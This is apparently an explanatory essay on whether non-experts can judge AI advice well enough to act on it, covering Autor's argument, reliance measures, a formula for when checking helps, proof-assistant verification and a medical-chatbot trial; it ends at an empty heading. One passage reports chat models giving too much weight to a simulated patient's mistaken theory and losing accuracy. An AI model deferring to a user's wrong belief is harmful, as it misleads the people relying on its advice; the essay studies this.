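# Whether non-experts can judge AI advice well enough to act on it

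## The claim that AI can spread expertise, and the objection about checking

Expertise democratization is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) can let workers with less training perform tasks now reserved for highly trained experts. A nurse might take over some of a doctor's decisions, or a legal assistant some of a senior lawyer's drafting. The idea gained force once large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to answer anyone's questions about medicine, law and business in ordinary prose. Critics respond with the verification objection, which holds that non-experts, people without the training a task normally requires, cannot safely act on an AI's advice. They lack domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the field in question, and so, the critics argue, cannot detect the AI's errors or weigh its suggestions.

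### Autor's argument and the limit built into it

In his essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that AI can spread expertise. He starts by observing that expertise earns a premium only when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but the controllers earned nearly four times as much in 2022 because few people can do their job.

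Autor argues that computers widened such differences, although enthusiasts had expected easier access to information to narrow them. Computers took over work that follows explicit rules, much of it clerical and production work in the middle of the wage scale. They also gave doctors, lawyers and managers faster access to facts, which made those people's decisions more valuable. Modern AI learns from examples, so it picks up tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state its rules. That makes it useful in one-off cases that explicit rules do not cover. If experts are scarce because such cases require judgement, and AI can support that judgement, then workers with "foundational training" could take on some of the higher-stakes decisions. Autor says this is attainable but does not predict that it will happen.

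The essay's precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who may diagnose, treat and prescribe. The number employed in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Autor attributes this mostly to new training programmes, certification and changes in the law, and to a lesser extent to electronic records. So the precedent supports the fairly modest claim that, with better tools, people can do work with less training than it used to require, though a master's degree is still a lot of training. For evidence about AI itself, Autor cites three studies of programmers, writers and customer-service agents. In two of them, the weakest or newest workers gained most.

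Autor also limits the argument to people with some foundational knowledge. A homeowner who has never handled electrical pliers might try to replace an old fuse box by following a YouTube video. If the homeowner discovers partway through that the box differs slightly from the one in the video, there is a risk of shock or fire whether or not the work continues. An electrician could have used the same video well. Similarly, Autor says an experienced medical worker might learn to use an unfamiliar type of catheter with AI guidance, while an untrained adult might manage until something goes wrong. In the essay's metaphor, AI can add storeys to a sound building, but without a foundation of knowledge it is a "structural hazard". Autor's working-paper version of the argument, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), refers to workers with "complementary knowledge". In an interview with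 the podcaster Lynn Thoman, *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*, Autor again put foundational education before the tools. These phrases leave open how much training is enough, and what kind.

Autor's later work puts more emphasis on the limit and comes close to the verification objection that critics might raise against him. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, which work without oversight, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are no help to a layperson. They write that experts use chatbots to try out ideas and test intuitions, while novices often treat them as oracles, struggle to spot inaccuracies and lack efficient ways to check what they read. Checking every suggestion can also use up the time the AI saved.

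Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, ran a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Two-thirds of the lawyers, chosen at random, got an AI drafting assistant (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). Outside attorneys graded the drafts without knowing who had used the assistant. Access to it raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 would move an average drafter to about the 65th percentile.

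The researchers also had the lawyers review an application without AI. On this task, the gains went to lawyers with at least seven years in practice. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Rodchenko, reports that juniors showed no average gain, with more strong scores but also more low ones. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI had made performance more equal but skill less equal.

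Reviewing a draft is much like checking an AI's work, so the result is relevant to the objection, but the evidence is mixed. The juniors did not become better reviewers on average, but AI raised the quality of drafts across the board. The unaided test also does not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught while using it. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the full protocol. Google supplied the tool, paid the study's direct costs and employed all six of Autor's co-authors.

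Researchers also dispute who would profit from spreading expertise. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when machines take over an occupation's most expert tasks, more people qualify for the rest and wages tend to fall. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly put "expertise-leveling" technology in its own category and call only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers. But this concern about pay applies only if less trained workers can do the job, and those who raise the verification objection deny that they can.

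### The objection, premise by premise

Critics usually put the objection in a sentence or two, which hides how much it assumes. Spelled out, it runs:

1. AI advice on expert tasks is sometimes wrong.
2. Detecting that a given piece of advice is wrong takes domain knowledge.
3. The non-expert lacks that knowledge.
4. So the non-expert cannot tell the wrong advice from the right.
5. If some of the advice is wrong and a person cannot tell which, acting on it is unsafe, or at best no better than having no advice.
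6. So acting on AI advice is, for the non-expert, unsafe or no better than having none.

Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, and line 6 follows from lines 1, 4 and 5. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject at least one of the four premises.

Hardly anyone would reject premise 1. But "sometimes" covers both a system that errs in half its answers and one that errs once in ten thousand, and how much the argument matters in practice depends heavily on the error rate.

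Premise 2 is too strong because non-experts can catch some errors. A user with no accounting knowledge can notice when a spreadsheet formula gives the wrong total for three numbers. Other errors stay hidden from people without training. For example, Nordqvist points out that a patent claim can read smoothly but fail to match the scope of the intended invention. The share of errors that non-experts can catch in a given line of work is an empirical question.

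Premise 3 is not true by definition. A non-expert lacks the training normally required to do the task, but the argument works only if they also lack the knowledge required to detect a wrong answer, which may be a smaller body of knowledge or simply a different one. What a person still needs in order to use AI advice well is called residual expertise. Autor in effect grants premise 3 for the homeowner at the fuse box and denies it for the nurse. On this reading, Autor and the critics agree that the objection holds for a wholly untrained person facing a dangerous job, but disagree about how much training a person needs before it stops holding.

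Premise 5 combines two claims. The "no better" claim can be false even when all the earlier premises are true, because a person who accepts every answer will be right exactly as often as the AI is, and that may be far more often than they would be alone. The "unsafe" claim depends on how much harm a mistake does, and a rare error in a drug dose may outweigh many good answers.

### Which non-expert, and compared with whom

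The objection also depends on who is using the AI. Members of the public have no training in the field but often know facts about the case that the AI lacks. Patients, for example, know when the pain started and which pills they stopped taking. A novice in the occupation, such as a junior patent lawyer, has formal training but not years of experience with cases. A professional from another field has general habits of analysis and may be good at spotting weak arguments, but has no grounding in the subject. Autor's nurse is somewhere between the novice and the outside professional, since nursing and medicine share much of their knowledge. Applying a finding about one of these groups to the others requires further argument.

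Results depend on what the non-expert with AI advice is compared with: the same sort of person working unaided, an expert, or the AI working alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran an experiment with 573 business consultants on data-science tasks outside their skills. Consultants given ChatGPT and training in using it scored higher on three tasks than those without it, but they did not perform as well as expert data scientists. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks by itself, so the consultants were adding something. These results would be a success for a firm with no data scientist, but not for one thinking of dismissing its data scientists.

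The comparisons can also give different results in other ways. In the radiology experiment that Autor discusses, doctors with AI predictions did no better on average than doctors without them, although the AI alone outperformed most of the doctors. Which comparison matters depends on the available alternative, which is the patient's own unaided guess when no clinic is within reach and a specialist when a hospital could hire one. The comparison with the AI alone is relevant to whether a person should judge the advice at all before it is acted on. It also goes out of date fastest, because a new model can perform better while the person's knowledge stays the same.

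### The steps of using advice

Checking is only one part of using advice. If Autor's homeowner uses a chatbot instead of the video, the job has five steps.

1. Describe the problem. The homeowner must mention that the fuse box is very old, along with anything else that bears on the work, without knowing what does.
2. Notice errors. The reply may contain a false statement, or a true one about a different kind of box.
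3. Weigh the advice against what one knows. The chatbot says that the circuit is dead once the main switch is off, and a lamp on that circuit is still burning.
4. Choose among suggestions. The chatbot may propose a new panel, a partial repair or a call to an electrician. The call would be escalation, passing a doubtful case to an expert instead of deciding it oneself.
5. Carry it out. This takes insulated gloves and some practice with the tools, and the job may still depart from the plan.

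People do not always take the steps in this order. A homeowner who gets an odd reply, for example, may go back and describe the box again. The verification objection mainly concerns the second and third steps. Autor's catheter example fails at the fifth, where the instructions may be correct but the person following them lacks the manual training. Advice can also go wrong at the first step, even when the AI's knowledge is sound, if the user leaves out a fact that would have changed the answer. An experiment that records only the final outcome cannot show which step failed. The choice of remedy depends on this, since a warning label on doubtful answers does not help someone who asked about the wrong problem.

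### How researchers measure reliance

In a common experimental design, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. If answers are clearly right or wrong, researchers can measure how often people accept wrong advice (overreliance) and how often they reject right advice (underreliance). They need both rates to judge how well people use the advice, because a person can avoid underreliance by accepting everything the AI says, or overreliance by ignoring it.

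Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A hurried clerk may distrust a chatbot and use its answer anyway, so surveys of trust in AI do not measure reliance. Similarly, the first answer in the design matters because a person who gave the same wrong answer before seeing the advice may agree with the AI without having been influenced by it. Ibrahim and colleagues add a difficulty specific to language models, whose replies can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A reader may keep two paragraphs of a reply and discard the third, which a count of acceptances and rejections does not capture well.

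For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice. It records how far a person moves from a first answer towards the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (adviser's answer − first answer)

Suppose an office manager guesses that a job will take 20 hours, the AI estimates 60, and the manager settles on 30. The manager has moved 10 hours out of a possible 40, which is a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the person's first answer, because the divisor is zero.

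The weight also doesn't depend on the true answer. If the job really takes 55 hours, the manager moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. If it takes 22, even that small move increased the error from 2 hours to 8. To call a weight too low or too high, researchers need a benchmark, such as the weight that would have brought the answers closest to the truth over many cases. Automation neglect means giving the machine's advice less weight than it deserves relative to the person's own information, and automation bias means giving it more.

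## When checking an answer does better than accepting it

A person who accepts every answer is right as often as the AI, with no effort, so a person who checks has to be right more often than that. Whether they are depends on how often the AI is right, how closely the answers they doubt match the ones it gets wrong, and what they do when they doubt an answer.

### What checking repairs and what it spoils

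Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is right. The person either accepts the answer or doubts it and replaces it. Their hit rate, h, is the share of wrong answers they doubt, and their false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right answers they doubt. The replacement is right with probability q_w when the AI was wrong and q_r when the AI was right.

Checking improves the result if the AI is wrong, the person doubts it and the replacement is right. That happens with probability (1 − p) · h · q_w. Checking makes the result worse if the AI is right, the person doubts it anyway and the replacement is wrong, which happens with probability p · f · (1 − q_r). In every other case the final answer is as right or as wrong as the AI's was. So the gain over accepting everything is

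gain = (1 − p) · h · q_w − p · f · (1 − q_r)

On a yes/no question, doubting an answer means reversing it. The replacement is then right whenever the AI was wrong (q_w = 1) and wrong whenever the AI was right (q_r = 0). The gain shrinks to (1 − p) · h − p · f, and it is positive only if

h / f > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, which are 4 to 1 if it is 80% accurate and 19 to 1 if it is 95% accurate.

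If a user doubts 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, checking improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the user corrects 12 of the 20 wrong answers in every 100 and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy rises by 4 points. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the user corrects 3 of the 5 wrong answers and spoils 9.5 of the 95 right ones, so accuracy falls by 6.5 points. The same user does worse with the more accurate AI because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil.

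Many questions have more than two possible answers, so a person may spot an error without being able to fix it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and the user rejects 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the user's replacement is correct for 30% of the rejected wrong answers and half of the rejected right ones, the user fixes 3.6 answers in 100 and spoils 4, so accuracy falls by 0.4 points. The verification objection focuses on detecting errors, but this user detects them fairly well and still does no better than by accepting every answer.

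The formula also explains why it seldom helps non-experts to work out the answer themselves and doubt the AI whenever the two disagree. Suppose that on yes/no questions the person alone is right with probability a, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They disagree with a wrong AI answer whenever they are right, so h = a, and with a right one whenever they are wrong, so f = 1 − a. The condition becomes a / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p), which holds only if a is greater than p. Redoing the task therefore works only for someone who is better at it than the AI. Anyone else needs a good sense of which of their own answers to trust, or a way of checking that is easier than doing the task.

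*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a closely related condition. If people always keep the AI's answer when they agree with it, their final answers are more accurate than the AI's only when they override it correctly more often than wrongly. The paper also gives counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision, so the formula can be tried on real decisions.

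In one of the studies, 12 radiologists judged 120 knee scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. If every departure from the AI's answer counts as a doubt, they had a hit rate of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. That ratio of 3.3 was below the 4 they needed, and they were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI. In another study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI that was right 73% of the time. They overrode only 42% of its errors but also only about 5% of its right answers, and they were 7 points more accurate than the AI. The endoscopists caught a smaller share of errors than the radiologists but did better relative to their AI, because they rarely overrode a right answer and their AI was wrong more often. Both groups were trained clinicians, and untrained users may well have worse rates.

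### Passing doubtful cases to an expert

Someone who cannot correct an answer can still escalate it to an expert. A false alarm then takes some of the expert's time but leaves the right answer in place. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the user from the earlier example flags 3 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones in every 100, so 24% of the 12.5 flags are real errors. If the expert always settles the matter correctly, escalation is worthwhile as long as an expert review costs less than 24% of what an error costs.

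The table shows how the figures change with the AI's accuracy, for a user with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on yes/no questions. The last column also gives the most worth paying for an expert to check an answer, as a share of the cost of an error.

| AI accuracy | Ratio h/f needed to gain by reversing | Change in accuracy from reversing | Answers flagged | Flags that are real errors |
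|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | +4.0 points | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 points | 15% | 40% |
| 95% | 19 | −6.5 points | 12.5% | 24% |
| 99% | 99 | −9.3 points | 10.5% | 6% |

An expert who checked answers picked at random from the 95% AI would find an error in one of 20. Among the answers a non-expert flagged, about one in four would be wrong, so the non-expert's doubts make the expert's time nearly five times as productive. The same doubts would do harm if the non-expert acted on them without the expert. The expert must also be accurate. One who is right on only 90% of the flagged cases rescues 2.7 answers and spoils nearly 1, which lowers the most a check can cost and still be worthwhile from 24% of an error's cost to 14%.

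Disagreement between a person and an AI can show which cases need a second opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule under which the two judge each case separately and a second person decides if they differ. In simulations on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters from skin cancer to faked videos, the rule was more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. But it required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it is practical only where second opinions are cheap. The AI's own confidence can also determine which cases go to a person. In the experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), handing over the cases in which the AI was less sure gave more accurate results than using the AI's ratings alone, because the human ratings in those cases were better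 than the AI's.

### When one mistake costs more than another

So far every mistake has counted the same. If they differ in cost, the yes/no condition becomes

h / f > [p / (1 − p)] × (cost of spoiling a right answer ÷ cost of leaving a wrong one)

Suppose an app tells people whether a mole looks harmless, and 5 of every 100 moles it calls harmless are cancerous. Suppose also that a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as a needless appointment. Always trusting the app means 5 missed cancers, which is as bad as 100 needless appointments. Always seeing a doctor means 95 needless appointments. Someone who doubts 60% of the app's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and sees a doctor only when in doubt, misses 2 cancers and makes 9.5 needless appointments, which together are as bad as 49.5 needless appointments. That is about half the harm of always trusting the app, even though accuracy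 is 6.5 percentage points lower.

How readily a user should overrule an app depends on which answer it gave. If the app calls a mole suspicious and the user wrongly overrules it, a cancer goes untreated, so the user should hardly ever overrule that answer.

### The case for accepting without checking

As the table shows, the ratio a checker needs climbs steeply as the AI improves. At 99% accuracy, a person would have to be 99 times as likely to doubt a wrong answer as a right one. Hardly anybody without training will manage that, and many experts won't either. But a non-expert who can't verify such an AI's answers can still gain a great deal by accepting them. In one of the data sets that Berger and colleagues used, people tried to pick out fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they were right 51% of the time, about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Copying the AI would have raised their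 accuracy by 36 percentage points. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which leaving the decision to the AI also beat combinations of human and AI.

Such results count against the "no better" half of the objection's fifth premise, but a user can act on them only with some reason to believe that p is high. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out that an AI's accuracy profile generally has to be estimated from cases that humans have already verified. So a person who defers to the AI still depends on verification that somebody else did earlier, on cases that ought to resemble their own. A developer's published exam score may be a poor guide to how well the same model answers a vague question from a worried parent.

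Checking can also help when the user knows where the AI tends to fail, even if its average accuracy is high. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, but 4 of its 5 errors per 100 answers are about drug doses for small children, which make up a tenth of the cases. It is right 60% of the time on those doses and almost 99% of the time elsewhere. A user who corrects 60% of the AI's errors but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones loses 6.5 points of accuracy by checking everything, compared with accepting everything. Checking only the children's doses gains 1.8 points. This gain comes entirely from knowing where the AI tends to fail, not from judging individual answers better, and it takes much less learning than paediatrics. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, makes the same point about firms, that oversight is cheaper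 if the AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

Human inspectors miss rare targets more often than common ones, so *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that AI output can become harder to verify as it becomes more accurate and its errors become rarer. A rise in volume can also outweigh a fall in the error rate. In the paper's example, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency while better screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals rise by half.

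### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers are easy to check once someone has found them. A clear recent example comes from pure mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that send one point to another by polynomial formulas. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, no two neighbouring points can land on the same spot. The conjecture was that the map can then be undone completely, so that no two points land on the same spot, however far apart they start. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* records that Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions in July 2026 and credited it to Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic.

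The counterexample is a map made of three formulas in x, y and z, the shortest of which is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. If the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, each formula must give the same value at all three. At the first point, every term of the shortest formula is zero. At the second, the formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and at the third, −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0. A reader can check this with school algebra. The other two formulas take a little longer, and a computer algebra program will confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

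Finding the formulas was much harder than checking them. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification "extremely quick" but notes that the determinant could have contained more than a thousand unwanted terms, all of which happen to cancel. There are far fewer coefficients to adjust than conditions to meet, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Someone who could never have found the map and doesn't know why it works can still confirm that it does. In the formula, h is close to 1 and f is close to 0, regardless of the checker's training.

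The form of the answer makes this possible. Other claims about the same conjecture have been very hard to check. In 2004 the mathematician Mel Hochster announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-dimensional case, in an email that Ian Agol (2004) forwarded as *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*. Hochster had spent about 100 hours checking every detail and wrote, "It is correct." MathWorld still lists the two-dimensional case as open. A long proof can fail at any step, and a leading specialist's careful reading was not enough to settle this one.

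Mathematicians can now hand that sort of reading to a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used one called Isabelle to verify Alpöge's map in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Such checks let people get reliable answers even when they could not judge the proofs themselves. Heise online's *Creative solution* reports that Liam Price, 23, gave GPT-5.4 Pro one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the model solved it from a single prompt. Price told a reporter, "I don't even know what this problem is," but another proof assistant, Lean, verified the result.

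The program confirms that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. A person still has to judge whether that was the statement people cared about. When one Erdős problem turned out to have a very short solution, a participant in a Lean community discussion thought it reasonable to guess that the statement "was just written down wrong". Software tests have the same weakness, because a program can pass all of them and still do something its owner never wanted. So even someone with a perfect checker still needs some expertise, namely knowing what they meant to ask.

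Outside mathematics, easy checks are usually partial. For example, a user can look up whether a court case cited by a chatbot exists. If it does not, the user is almost certainly right to doubt the answer, but a real case may still fail to support the chatbot's point. This check therefore misses many errors but raises hardly any false alarms. If it raised none, f and the loss term in the formula would be zero, and the check could not lower accuracy, however accurate the AI is. A few such checks may be more useful to a non-expert than general suspicion, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

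### Results that come late or never

Much expert advice cannot be tested this way when the decision is made. The delay before the truth comes out can vary widely. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the examples of a programmer, who learns within milliseconds that code will not compile, and an investor, who may wait years to learn whether a young company was worth the money. They call verification "easy" where checking an answer takes much less work than fully understanding it, as with the predicted shape of a protein, and "shaky" where technical ability has advanced faster than the ability to check the results. One of their shaky cases is thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

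Late results are a problem for people who defer to an AI as well as for those who check its answers. Deferring is sensible if the AI is known to have a high probability p of being right, and people learn p by comparing past answers with what happened. If outcomes take ten years to arrive, the track record is for a model that is no longer used, and its p may not match that of the current model.

Sometimes the outcome cannot show whether advice was good, because people never see what would have happened without it. A shop owner who raises prices on a chatbot's advice sees the next year's sales but not what they would have been at the old prices, so a good year does not show that the advice was good. Similarly, a patient who takes a remedy for a cold and recovers cannot tell from the recovery whether the remedy helped. In these cases people tend to judge the advice by how plausible it sounds,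 and language models are very good at making advice sound plausible whether or not it is right.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues build an economic theory on this difference. As AI makes answers cheap to produce, they argue, the human capacity to verify them becomes the limit on growth. Their cost of verifying a task is

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

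In one economic theory of AI, a firm can safely automate a task if the AI does it for less than a worker's wage and verification costs less than the firm's budget for it. If the AI is cheap but verification is too expensive, the task falls into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have an incentive to use the AI unchecked. The theory predicts that this zone will grow, since computing power expands much faster than human experience. It also accounts well for why AI spread first to chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

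The arithmetic above casts doubt on the assumptions behind its more dramatic conclusions. In the model, AI work that is too expensive for anyone to verify adds nothing to productive capacity, even if the AI is perfectly aligned with what people want. But an unchecked AI that is right 95% of the time plainly produces something of value, and on many tasks it produces more value than would remain after a person checked its work. The cost formula includes no error rate or false alarms, so the model cannot represent cases where verification is affordable but makes things worse.

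Experience enters the cost formula only as a divisor, so a checker with a tenth of the experience costs ten times as much at the same wage but still completes the check. The verification objection is the stronger claim that people without domain knowledge will miss some errors however long they look. The model therefore assumes away the limit on non-experts that is in dispute. In the model, experts' wages may also rise faster than their experience saves time, making the expert the more expensive verifier. That matters for a hospital budget, but it would favour the novice only if the novice's check were equally good.

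Catalini and colleagues also define verification in a way that helps keep it scarce. Once a check becomes measurable, as with a software test, they count it as ordinary execution, so every check that becomes easy to run leaves the category. Proof assistants show how many checks this could exclude. Their warning against having one AI check another is better founded. Two models with the same blind spots will make the same errors, so the second will catch few of the first's. A proof assistant avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules and does not share the model's blind spots.

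Other economists ask whether a worker who is able to check will bother to. If the AI is nearly always right, a worker paid for accuracy earns almost as much by approving everything. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize a result of Bastani and Cachon. They prove that, under a simple payment for correct results, the pay needed to keep people checking grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. Cutting errors from 5% to 0.5% multiplies that minimum by ten. More elaborate payments for accuracy also grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They propose planting some wrong answers and paying a bonus for each one a worker corrects, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the AI errs. The planted errors also show the employer how often each worker catches a wrong answer, though not how often the worker rejects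 a correct one.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose between doing a task themselves, giving it to the AI and checking the result, and giving it to the AI without checking. In the model, a worker's benefit changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny difference in checking ability can lead one worker to check the AI's work carefully and a nearly identical colleague not to check it at all, even though neither is irrational or biased. The employer of the worker who doesn't check may end up worse off than before the AI arrived.

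Both models include the errors that a checker catches, which are the first half of the gain formula, but leave out the right answers that a checker spoils, so more effort always means more accuracy. That may be a fair approximation for a careful expert labelling images. For a non-expert checking an AI that is right 95% of the time, more vigilance could produce more false alarms along with more catches, and the false alarms could easily reduce accuracy by more than the catches improve it.

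## Asking the question and understanding the reply

Developers usually measure an AI's accuracy on questions that an expert has written out in full. A patient or a tenant has to write their own question, and may not know which facts to include. They also have to recognise which part of the reply matters. Advice can fail at either point even if it contains no errors. Someone who leaves out the decisive symptom may get advice that is sound for the symptoms they described, so checking the advice would not reveal the problem.

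### A trial with the British public

The best evidence on both problems comes from a randomized trial led by the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what to mention.

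The researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms. In three of them, people used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Participants in the control arm used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each arm produced 600 responses, in which participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

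When the models received the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, at 47%, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. About 43% of all responses identified the right course of action, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on this measure. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

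The 60-point gap between the models and their users on naming conditions probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Someone who understood the chatbot perfectly but wrote down only one of its suggestions could be marked wrong. Scoring the choice of action avoids this problem, and the gap there was about 13 points and not statistically significant for Llama 3. The models' own advice on where to go was also wrong in more than four cases out of ten, so users who followed it would still have made many mistakes.

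### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before the reply and how much after it.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
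| Named in the user's final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition is named falls from 95% to 69% in the conversation, and then by at least another 34 points in the user's answer. About half of the users who saw a relevant condition left it out of their answer, assuming every correct answer came from the chatbot. The proportion was higher if some users thought of the condition themselves.

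To explain the first drop, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The participant had these everyday facts in writing, but recognizing that they could point to gallstones takes medical knowledge. A lack of domain knowledge can therefore make the advice worse before the user has any advice to check.

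Two participants with the scenario of bleeding around the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The omission mattered, but GPT-4o should still have recommended urgent care to the second person, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. In other conversations, the models focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, or added wrong suggestions to an initially correct answer.

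The second drop came from choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant. Choosing at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants' judgement added less than five percentage points.

A few users did better than this average suggests. One deliberately held back a fact and later used it to test the conditions the chatbot proposed. This takes little medical training, since a user can ask whether a proposed illness would explain a symptom they haven't mentioned. In another conversation, Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the user steered it back to the right answer. But two other participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI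 seemed pretty confident".

The participants were acting as patients, which could bias the results in either direction. They earned £2.25 and had no pain to worry about, so they had less reason to persist than a real patient. But they had a clear written account of the symptoms, while real patients have to notice their symptoms and find words for them.

### How the wording steers the answer

A user can mention every relevant fact and still steer the AI towards a wrong answer. Several participants in the Oxford trial mainly asked closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. Asking about stress makes the chatbot more likely to discuss it.

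Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used simulated patients to measure how a patient's mistaken belief affects a model's answers. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient in 1,273 cases from a medical exam. After three rounds of conversation, six models, including GPT-4o-Mini, tried to pick the right answer from four options. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a wrong answer and stressed whatever seemed to support it, while still mentioning the facts that contradicted it, with less emphasis.

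The slanted version lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell to 25%, no better than guessing. Telling the models to watch for the patient's bias helped little and inconsistently. Giving the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model raised accuracy by 10 to 39 points for most of the models. So the conversations still contained enough information for a right answer, but the original models had given too much weight to the patient's theory.

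The simulated patients never gave up their wrong belief, but real patients might. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the belief affected the larger ones much less than the smaller ones, so the effect may well be weaker in current models. Even so, users can easily guard against it by describing their symptoms before offering a theory about them.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

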